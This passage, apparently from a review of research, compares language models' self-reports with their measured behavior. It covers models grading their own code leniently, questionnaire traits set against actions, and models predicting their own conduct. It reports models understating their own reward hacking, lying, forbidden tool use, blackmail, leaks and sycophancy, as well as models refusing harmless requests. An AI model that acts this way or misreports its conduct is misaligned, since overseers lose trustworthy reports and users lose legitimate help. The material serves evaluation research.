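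These figures are not signed gaps, because errors on failed work can only be favorable. GPT-5's code failed 337 of 5,685 tests. The 128 failures that GPT-5 wrongly passed would raise its own score by 2.3 points, while its false passes for unrelated models would raise theirs by about 0.4. Correct code that it wrongly failed would lower the scores. About 3% of GPT-5's verdicts, roughly 2,000, were wrong, and the published error rates imply that only about 500 of these were false passes, so GPT-5 was too harsh a grader overall. Its signed gap on its own work could be positive, zero or negative, because there is no count of how often it wrongly failed its own correct code.

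The difference in leniency toward failures may arise partly because a strong programmer's few mistakes tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that better models' failures were harder to judge. To allow for this, they compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own failures as to pass Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and twelve times as likely to pass them as to pass Qwen 3 235B's. Even when two programs failed the same test, though, one may have contained an obvious bug and the other a subtle one.

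A model might also misread a problem when writing code, misread it the same way when grading, and so pass code that fits its misreading. This would not help another model that understood the problem but made a small mistake. The first model would rate its own work too highly, but not because the work was its own.

The results for related models fit this explanation. GPT-5 was about twelve times as likely to pass the failures of gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as those of unrelated models. Gpt-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, with ratios of 9 and 6, whereas a judge that only favored itself should have been more lenient toward its own. Both results make sense if related models tend to misread problems in the same way and GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot.

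The IFEval benchmark uses simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, so there is less to misread. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on it, but only two of those ratios were reliably above 1. Gemma 3 27B, one of those two judges, was very lenient in general and slightly more lenient to itself, wrongly passing 95% of its own failures and 88% of those of unrelated models.

More reasoning did not remove the difference. When the researchers set a reasoning level for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval instead of using the default, its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

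### Familiar style and recognized authorship

The judges' instructions did not name the author of any output. A judge that favored its own work must therefore have recognized it or responded to something else about it, such as a familiar style. Similarly, a writer who prefers short sentences may prefer her own essay in a blind reading without suspecting that it is hers. Her choice reflects her taste in prose, so it is weak evidence of her opinion of herself.

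In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own output because it is more familiar to them. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Pombal and colleagues calculated perplexity for nine models with publicly available weights and compared how judges rated their own and other models' work within the most familiar quarter of outputs. On LiveCodeBench, the judges were still 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models' failures. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on IFEval, where the interval included 1. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole preference on code, although outputs within the same quarter can still differ in familiarity.

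The researchers also asked these nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for work that a judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for work that it failed to recognize. So the judges were harsher on their own unrecognized failures than on other models' failures. The pattern was weaker on the medical answers, and on IFEval the two ratios were too close to tell apart.

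This is the best evidence in the study that authorship matters, but a judge may instead claim a program as its own because the program looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. Swapping the authors' names, as described earlier, would test the effect of believed authorship. To test the effect of style, a researcher could have another model reword each answer without changing its content. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause.

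### A panel of models as the criterion

For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a panel of five models as the standard, because no program can check whether an answer explains a risk clearly or recommends emergency care at the right moment. They measured how much each judge's scores differed from the panel's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove its general leniency.

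The table shows the score out of 100 that each of five judges gave its own work. The last column, calculated from the same data, shows the average score that the other eleven judges gave that work.

| Model | Graded by itself | Graded by the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −4.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.1 | 0.0 |

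Scout seems to overrate its own answers by 2.6 points, but the other judges overrated them by almost as much, so very little of that excess is specific to Scout's self-ratings. By the other measure, Scout graded its own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models, giving undeserved credit for 25% of its own failures and 31% of theirs. The corresponding figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 17% and 24%. Gemma 3 12B rated its own answers lower than either the panel or the other judges did.

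Seven of the twelve judges rated their own work above their own baseline, and five rated it below. A regression pooling the judges showed no overall effect of grading one's own work. Pombal and colleagues attribute this partly to self-preferring and self-deprecating judges canceling each other out. These results support claims about particular models, such as Gemma 3 4B, better than a general claim that language models inflate the grades of their own work.

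Even the claims about particular models are only as reliable as the panel, and some judges helped set the standard used to assess them. The panel included gpt-oss-120B, whose ratio was exactly 1.00, suggesting no self-preference. When the researchers removed its vote, the ratio rose to 1.30. Removing the Llama vote hardly changed Scout's and Maverick's ratios, so the panel's makeup does not explain why those two rated their own work harshly.

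Judges can also share mistakes, which adding more models may not fix. Pombal and colleagues examined five judges' verdicts on LiveCodeBench tests that every model's code had failed, so any agreement beyond chance about which ones passed must come from shared errors. Agreement was weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.31 on IFEval. A majority vote of five judges, including GPT-5, passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. A researcher who used that vote as the criterion would have credited GPT-5 with tests it had failed, and so underestimated how much it overrates its own work.

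A panel's errors can also make a model's accurate rating of its own work look inflated. The panel gave GPT-5's medical answers 71 out of 100, the highest score of any model. If the answers were even better in ways the panel missed, GPT-5's higher grade for itself may have been right. Large models like those on the panel scored only 0.61 to 0.68 on HealthBench's own test of judges, where 1 is perfect, so the panel could easily have made such errors.

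Human graders can also adopt a model's mistakes. Min and colleagues examined an earlier summarization benchmark whose annotators had seen a label suggested by a model, and found that 95% of the annotators' errors matched the suggestion. For their own benchmark, they instead showed annotators a model's arguments for and against each sentence. Two experts rechecked samples from both benchmarks and judged 93% of the labels made with opposing arguments to be correct, compared with 80% of those made with a single suggestion.

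## Trait and value questionnaires checked against behavior

A model's rating of its own caution is harder to check than its estimate that a patch has a 73% chance of passing a test, because researchers must first decide which behavior counts as cautious and how much of that behavior a given rating implies. Most researchers decide only which behavior counts, then correlate it with questionnaire scores instead of calculating the difference between the two. They can therefore show whether self-ratings predict behavior, but not whether the ratings are too high.

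Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with their choices. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, overstating their altruism by 11.9 points (95% interval 7.1 to 16.7). The correlation between self-rating and behavior across models was .36, with an interval from −.04 to .66, so it remains unclear whether the models that rated themselves as more altruistic also behaved more altruistically.

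### Altruism claimed and altruism chosen

The self-rating came from 15 statements that each model rated from 1 to 7. Most described how the model advises users, for instance by encouraging small favors or suggesting cooperative ways out of a conflict. Andric reversed the scores of three statements that described selfish attitudes, averaged all 15, and converted the result to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so the average score of 5.65 became 77.5%.

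Andric measured behavior by asking the models to advise a friend in 17 situations, three times each, answering only A or B. The friend might have $100 to keep or give away, or a free Saturday to spend resting or helping a neighbor move. An earlier version offered a balanced third option, but every model chose it every time.

Self-ratings exceeded behavior by more than 5 points in 18 models and fell short by more than 5 points in one, Llama 3.1 8B. The other five were within 5 points. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

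| Model | Claimed | Chose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3 | 56.2 | +33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.5 | 64.6 | +23.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 85.4 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2 | 62.5 | −17.3 |

The 5-point band is too narrow for so few scenarios. Changing one of a model's 17 answers shifts its score by about 6 points, enough to move it into or out of the band. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, with gaps of about 5.5 points, could easily have counted as accurate.

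The size of the average gap depends partly on how Andric turned ratings into percentages. Dividing 5.65 by 7 would give 81% and a gap of 15 points. Treating the seven answers as equal bands and using the middle of each would give 74% and still leave a gap of 8 points.

A bigger problem is that many of the statements contain words such as "usually", "often" and "sometimes". Suppose a model recommends the generous option 65% of the time. It can truthfully give a 7 to the statement that it usually does so, but the conversion counts that 7 as 100%. A model that agreed fully with every such statement could therefore show a gap of 35 points without saying anything false.

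Yes-saying could also produce a gap of this size. Twelve of the 15 statements describe altruistic attitudes or advice, so a model that answered 7 to every statement would score 80%, slightly above the actual average. Andric lists a tendency to endorse positive self-descriptions as a possible explanation. Comparing answers to the 12 altruistic statements with answers to the three selfish ones would help test for yes-saying.

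Some of the scenarios also require more than the matching statements describe, so a model that gave sensible advice would lose points on them. One statement is about suggesting that users donate some of their spare money, but in the matching scenario the friend must donate all of the $100 or none. In another scenario, the friend sees a stranger drowning and can swim out or wait for help. Waiting counts as the selfish choice, although water-safety courses generally teach untrained bystanders not to swim out.

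The 11.9-point gap is therefore weak evidence of inflation, and its exact size means little. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model faced the same statements and scenarios. Grok 4 Fast claimed more altruism than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its measured altruism was 29 points lower. No conversion of the ratings would reverse either difference.

### Questionnaire statements rewritten as dilemmas

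A better test would derive the behavior from the statements themselves. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this with questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept 155 statements they could reword as advice. For example, a statement about trying to see the viewpoint of someone who has upset you became a recommendation to do so. For each statement, a language model then wrote 16 dilemmas, each with one action that fit the statement and one that went against it.

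Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept only those all three approved. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements, the checkers rejected 87% of them, compared with 8% normally. This is good evidence that the dilemmas test what the statements describe.

Twenty-five models rated the statements and gave advice on the 2,262 remaining dilemmas, 20 times each. They could write freely but had to recommend one action. Ten people per dilemma also chose the action they preferred. In most studies of this kind, a model's behavior can differ from an accurate self-rating because the situation clearly calls for an exception. For example, a model may truthfully report that it recommends considering the other person's viewpoint, yet advise against it when that person is plainly doing harm. To address this, the researchers compared self-ratings with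 advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people chose the same action.

This rule excludes one of the more striking examples, in which a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone in the human sample preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking the trip.

Even on the dilemmas that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time, although all 25 rated their own impulsiveness below 4 on the seven-point scale. Since people generally regard impulsiveness as a fault, these self-ratings were more flattering than the models' advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not report a shared direction of mismatch for the other three traits. They found that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait.

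The impulsiveness result does not depend on an exact conversion from ratings to percentages, because it compares only the two midpoints, 4 on the scale and 50% of the dilemmas. But 50% is not a neutral midpoint. The researchers selected dilemmas that divided people, so that roughly 30% to 70% would favor the impulsive action in each one. A person of ordinary restraint might recommend that action about half the time and still reasonably disagree that people should act without thinking.

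Asking the human participants to rate the same statements would help explain the mismatch. If they also rated themselves below 4 and chose the impulsive action half the time, the mismatch would come from how the researchers selected the dilemmas. If their ratings were closer to 4, the models would look more self-flattering than people.

It is also easier to endorse a virtue in general than to recommend acting on it when that means giving something up. Agreeing that people should think before they act requires no sacrifice, whereas in the dilemma thinking first means losing the trip. The altruism questionnaire has the same weakness, though some of its statements mention personal sacrifices.

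*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' choices, rather than rating scales, to estimate how much weight they give to the environment. Simple one-off decisions, of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences, produced a high weight for every model. The weight was substantially lower in strategic games, where a model had to balance several goals. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. Because both environmental estimates use the same units, converting a rating cannot explain the drop. But both estimates come from choices, so the drop shows that models give the environment less weight when other goals compete, not that they describe themselves too favorably.

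### Self-reports compared across 25 models

Questionnaires written for people might predict models' behavior poorly because they ask about the wrong traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to rule this out by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Their answers were very stable, and 100 of the items grouped into five traits.

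Contreras sampled the models' behavior by giving each one 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows how the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings.

| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of the ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
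| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

The average correlation was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18, so the self-reports contained very little information about how people saw the models.

Part of the weakness could come from the human ratings, since noise in a criterion lowers every correlation with it. Contreras estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and measuring how well the halves agreed across models. The result is the reliability in the table, where 1 means no noise. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

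corrected r = r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

The self-reports were so stable that their reliability is close to 1 and hardly limits their correlation with the ratings. For verbosity, the ratings' reliability was .31, so even perfect self-reports could correlate with them at most at about .56 (√.31). The observed correlation of .40 is 71% of that maximum.

Even after the correction, the models' self-reports did not match people's ratings on the other traits. Guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, is the clearest case. People's ratings were more reliable for it than for any other trait, so the models evidently differed in how cautious they were, but their self-reports did not reflect those differences.

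The corrected correlation of .71 for verbosity is very uncertain. Before correction, its interval ran from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to response word count (.12), but this is limited evidence against the self-reports because the items were mostly about preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

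None of these correlations can show inflation, because they would be the same if every model had understated its caution by a full point. Contreras also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. This does not establish that Opus understates its caution in absolute terms, because standardized scores hide any error the models share.

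The result also depends on who rates the behavior. Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated .53 with language models' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference is statistically significant (p = .04), though Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. With model judges alone, the self-reports would have seemed fairly accurate.

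Inconsistency among the self-reports may be part of the problem. Sixty of the 300 items were short scenarios in which the model picked one of four options. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on ordinary statements about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07). If self-reports in one format do not predict self-reports in another, they are unlikely to predict behavior in open conversation.

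### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models two questionnaires designed for people. One covered self-regulation, and the other covered the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. They played a card game that measured risk-taking, sorted words in a test of social bias, rated their confidence in their answers to factual questions, and responded to moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with their first answer.

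About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The design made links between self-reports and behavior hard to detect. Han and colleagues looked for them within each model, across 27 combinations of prompts, temperature settings and repeated runs. Much of the variation this produces in a model's answers is random, so the trait itself may have varied too little to produce a detectable change in behavior. They also judged the links by whether they matched the human pattern, which is a debatable standard. If a model became less sycophantic whenever it rated itself as more agreeable, its self-reports would predict its behavior, but Han and colleagues would count this as a failure to match people.

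Deliberately changing the self-description gives better evidence. When researchers told models to play an agreeable character, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy on the moral dilemmas barely changed (a coefficient of 0.03, p = .67). So a prompt can change how a model describes itself with little effect on how it acts on this task. The new self-description was not necessarily wrong, though, because an agreeable person can disagree politely.

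Han and colleagues also compared six base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions rated themselves more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, as would be expected if training taught models to describe themselves flatteringly. But only instruction-trained models did the behavioral tasks, so the two groups' behavior might have differed in the same direction as their self-ratings.

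Self-ratings can also become more favorable without further training. Contreras cites earlier work in which models' Big Five answers moved toward the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more questions, apparently because they had detected that they were being evaluated. Part of a favorable gap between self-ratings and behavior can therefore come from the questionnaire's length alone.

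### Asking about a specific task

Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers as *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether more specific questions predict behavior better. It compared Big Five items with items based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts a person's actions from their intentions and attitudes toward a particular act. For example, a Big Five item asks whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a planned-behavior item asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a specific card game.

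Eleven models answered specific items and Big Five questions and did four tasks. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items predicted the models' behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of .40 across the honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks. The best Big Five traits correlated with behavior on those three tasks at only .06 to .07.

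The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behavior matched across the two types of session under the same settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
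| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The self-reports stopped predicting sycophancy because the questions had been shaping the behavior. Each questionnaire described one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Models tended to adopt the policy they had just been asked about, without being told to. With the questionnaire removed, their sycophancy changed and the correlation disappeared.

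Most of the correlation remained on the honesty task, which measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether it held up on review. This is some of the best evidence that a questionnaire can predict a model's behavior in a new conversation. It may not be typical, because only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behavior across all the tasks. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not produce such a link in any other model.

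On implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped answers in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But anyone who used the self-report to choose an unbiased model or prompt would tend to choose a more biased one. The reversal also lowers the average same-conversation correlation across all four tasks to .25.

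### Preferences and what follows from them

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report the strongest correlations, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked five models to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, then ranked the recipients by how often each model preferred them. Asking separately for a direct ranking of 36 of the recipients gave nearly the same order, with correlations of .91 to .92.

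In new conversations, the models advised users which of two recipients to support. This advice correlated almost perfectly with the models' stated preferences (.94 to .98). When the models instead suggested how to divide $100,000, the correlations were .80 to .91. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the prompt asking for advice described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

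Refusals are a better test because a model that refuses does not name a favorite. All five models often declined to give donation advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. It took more attempts for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of .57 to .83.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that a user would donate prize money to a named recipient if the models answered reading questions correctly. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, but with only ten recipients and five runs of each task per recipient, they could have missed a small one.

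Success rates may also be too coarse a measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. This gives some evidence that preferences can affect effort, but a change in effort might not change the success rate if the tasks are very easy or very hard. In contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between preferences and behavior in seven models, even though their choices were highly consistent. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average.

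Preferring one charity over another does not make models look better or worse, so even a perfect correlation between their preferences and their advice would not show whether they overrate their own generosity.

### Why the correlations differ so much

The correlations in these studies range from strongly negative to almost 1, and comparisons within single studies show some of the reasons. When Kocielnik and colleagues changed only the questionnaire, specific questions predicted behavior better than broad ones. When they then changed only the context, so that the model could no longer see its answers, those answers stopped predicting sycophancy. The donation study compared the same preferences with behaviors less and less like the original question, and the correlations fell from nearly perfect for advice to moderate or strong for refusals and inconsistent for accuracy.

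Comparisons between studies are less certain because the researchers also correlated different things.

| What the models reported | Behavior | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General habits, such as caution | Responses rated by people | 25 models | .09 on average |
| General altruism | 17 forced choices | 24 models | .36 |
| Attitude to honest confidence in one task | That task, in a new conversation | Settings of each model | .53 |
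| Preferences between recipients | Refusals to give advice | 72 recipients, for each model | .57 to .83 |
| Preferences between recipients | Choice of recipient for a user | 72 recipients, for each model | .94 to .98 |

Models use rating scales differently, which adds noise to any ranking of them. One model may give a 5 only to behavior it shows constantly, while another gives a 5 to any statement that sounds agreeable. These habits cancel out when a single model compares 72 recipients, and choices between pairs don't use a rating scale.

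The donation study also had more data per model. Each recipient appeared in 355 preference questions per model, while the human ratings in Contreras's study covered only about 12 responses per model. The correction for reliability accounts for some of the noise from having so few responses, but it does not make up for the small sample of 25 models.

But comparing answers within one model does not guarantee a strong correlation. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked whether each model was more likely to follow the statements it endorsed most strongly than the others. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They caution against treating the negative results as a stable reversal. Their statements were fairly specific, but a model rated a general recommendation and then faced dilemmas that gave it reasons to recommend something else. In the donation study, by contrast,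 the model chose between the same two recipients both times.

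## Models' predictions of their own conduct

Researchers can ask a model how often it will do a specific thing, then count how often it does it. This avoids converting questionnaire ratings into rates. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used this method for nine kinds of conduct. As a control, they also asked the models the same questions about AI agents in general.

### Giving in to a user who is wrong

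One of Blandfort and Pawar's tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions per subject from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. A model that got 15 chemistry questions right and then abandoned 6 of those answers would have a rate of 40% for chemistry.

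Separately, the model read a short description of this situation for each subject and estimated how many times in 100 it would switch to the user's answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 for every subject, but it actually switched more often in some subjects than in others.

The researchers also showed Llama the exact questions and asked for a prediction on each. Averaged by subject, these predictions correlated at .20 with the measured rates at which Llama gave in. The average rate at which other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of .37.

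### Nine tests and twelve models

Six of the other tests also measured conduct that a developer would worry about or want to monitor. They covered biased decisions about loans and jobs, picking a wrong exam answer because it earns more points (reward hacking), lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure (a benchmark called PropensityBench), breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers, and extreme scenarios in which the model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. An eighth test counted how often the airline agent handed a customer to a human. The ninth measured something desirable, accuracy on the MMLU questions.

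The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without hidden reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of predicting what these models would do. For each one, they correlated predicted with measured rates across the situations in a test, then averaged over models and tests. These are six of the results:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
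|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | .04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | .16 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | .24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

The models could hardly tell from a description alone in which situations they would misbehave more. Seeing the exact questions improved their predictions, but just as much when the researchers asked about AI agents in general as when they asked about the model itself. The 95% interval for the difference limits any advantage of asking a model about itself to .03. The models' predictions also fitted other models' behavior (.25) almost as well as their own (.27).

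Seeing their own record did not give models an advantage over an outside predictor either. Some models received their measured rates in other situations as examples, and their predictions correlated at .19 with the remaining rates. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting as an outside analyst from the same record, reached .28.

These correlations would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing particular to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior was unique to that model. The estimate was about 4% for accuracy on MMLU but 97% for breaking airline rules, where self-reports had a correlation of .01 with behavior. The failure on the airline test is therefore the more informative one, although each model faced only seven situations.

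The descriptions may also have been too vague for models to predict their behavior from. To check, the researchers had another model write new scenarios that fitted each description and observed how the models behaved in them. Their behavior in these scenarios correlated at only .14 with their behavior on the original tests, so a model that accurately predicted its behavior in such situations might still have scored poorly. This objection does not apply to the predictions models made after seeing the exact questions, at least on the five tests that don't involve a long series of actions.

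One result is weak evidence that models know their own tendencies. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves slightly improved on predictions based on other models' behavior (a partial correlation of .12), mainly for sycophancy and biased decisions. The improvement could also come just from reading the questions carefully. The three frontier models gave no better self-reports than the smaller ones, though the estimate is too rough to rule out a modest advantage.

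### What naming the model changes

Blandfort and Pawar subtracted the measured rate from the predicted rate to see whether the predictions were too high or too low. Across all nine tests, self-reports from a description were 19 points too low on average. For misconduct, a prediction that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

The table breaks this figure down by test and adds the results of the generic-agent control. All values are in percentage points, and small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

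| Conduct | Prediction for itself minus measured rate | Prediction for AI agents minus measured rate | Effect of naming the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 |
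| Handing a customer to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| Biased decisions (difference between groups) | −2 | −5 | +3 |

Naming the model lowered the predicted rate by 15 points on average (95% interval 11 to 19) on the first six tests, where a high rate is harmful. It raised predicted accuracy on exam questions by 7 points. It had almost no effect on predictions of biased decisions, which the researchers scored as a difference between groups that could be positive or negative.

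This is the most direct evidence to date that a model's self-rating is favorable partly because the question is about that model. The predicted and measured rates are on the same scale, so the gap can't come from converting between scales. The same models answered both versions, and a tendency to give low numbers would have lowered predicted accuracy too. General optimism about AI can't explain the difference between the two questions, because both are about AI.

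The control also shows that roughly a third of the understatement did not depend on whom the question was about. On average across the six tests of misconduct, weighted equally, models' predictions were about 22 points too low for themselves and 7 points too low for AI agents in general. The proportion differs greatly between tests. On PropensityBench, the models said they would never use a forbidden tool, but those in the average used one 42% of the time. Their predictions about AI agents in general were almost as wrong, so naming the model accounts for only 6 of the 42 points.

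Reward hacking shows the reverse problem, because the self-reports were nearly correct on average and the prediction for AI agents was far too high. Naming the model had its largest effect on this behavior, but a model that predicts it will behave better than other agents may be right. Without reward hacking, the average effect of naming the model falls from 15 points to about 11, which is still substantial.

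As with the better-than-average questions psychologists ask people, the models cannot all be right if AI agents in general behave like the twelve in this study. But the question doesn't specify which agents it refers to, so a recently released model with a lot of safety training might reasonably predict that it would behave better than most.

The averages also leave out every model that never misbehaved on a given test, because situations can't be ranked by a rate that is always zero. On PropensityBench, this removed both versions of GPT-5.5 and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 5, whose denials were accurate. Including them would reduce the 42-point understatement to about 32 points.

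### A statement of policy or a prediction

The wording of the question may change how a model interprets it. Blandfort and Pawar tested several wordings on the six smaller models. With the description held constant, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about a typical AI agent. They suggest that "would you" prompts a model to state a policy, whereas a question about AI agents prompts it to estimate a frequency. Similarly, a person who says "I would never cheat on a test" may be sincerely stating a principle but predicting their own behavior poorly.

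This could explain much of the effect on misconduct. It would also help explain the 27-point drop for handing a customer to a human, which is not clearly good or bad behavior. It does not explain why naming the model raised predicted accuracy, since exam accuracy is not a matter of policy. But that increase was only 7 points, on a single test.

On PropensityBench, at least, the effect may extend to any particular assistant, not only the model itself. The six smaller models also answered questions about one another by name. They denied misconduct for every named model, as they did for themselves, and only the question about unnamed agents produced varied answers.

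Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main predictions in advance and set aside part of the data for a single final test. They added the comparison between self and generic agent after seeing the results of that test, so they describe it as exploratory. They had correctly predicted that self-reported rates would be too low or accurate on average in every test. The effect was consistent across the six tests of misconduct, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a planned replication would make its size more certain.

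### Whether the models know better

A model may understate its misconduct because it has no better estimate or because it is withholding one. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making an admission easier, including the list experiment, which survey researchers use to ask people about embarrassing behavior. Respondents report only how many of the behaviors on a list apply to them. Some lists include the sensitive behavior and some don't, so the difference between the average counts shows how common it is without anyone admitting to it. For the models, the resulting estimates did not correlate with measured behavior.

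When the researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick about PropensityBench in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time, its answers were no longer all denials, and they correlated with its behavior at about .47. The same prompt did not have this effect on the other models.

The models predicted less reward hacking when the question described it more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% from a neutral description, but 0% when the question made clear that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. The models' stated rates therefore depend partly on how bad the behavior sounds. This could happen because a model has an accurate estimate but doesn't report it, or because it has no estimate and has learned that an assistant denies wrongdoing.

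Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from reluctance to admit bad conduct. Their results with the exact questions suggest that ignorance explains much of the error, since models predicted their own conduct no better than that of AI agents in general, and a prediction about agents in general doesn't require a model to admit anything about itself.

### Predicting refusals

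Models are much better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, with two paraphrases of each, and sorted them into five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A model predicted whether it would refuse each request, then received the request in a new conversation, where a classifier recorded whether it refused.

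Gondil separates two qualities of these predictions using signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. From these come sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the predictions separate refusals from answers, and the criterion (c), which measures any lean toward one prediction:

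d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. A negative c means the model is biased toward predicting refusal, and a positive c toward predicting compliance.

| Model | Correct predictions | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
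| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
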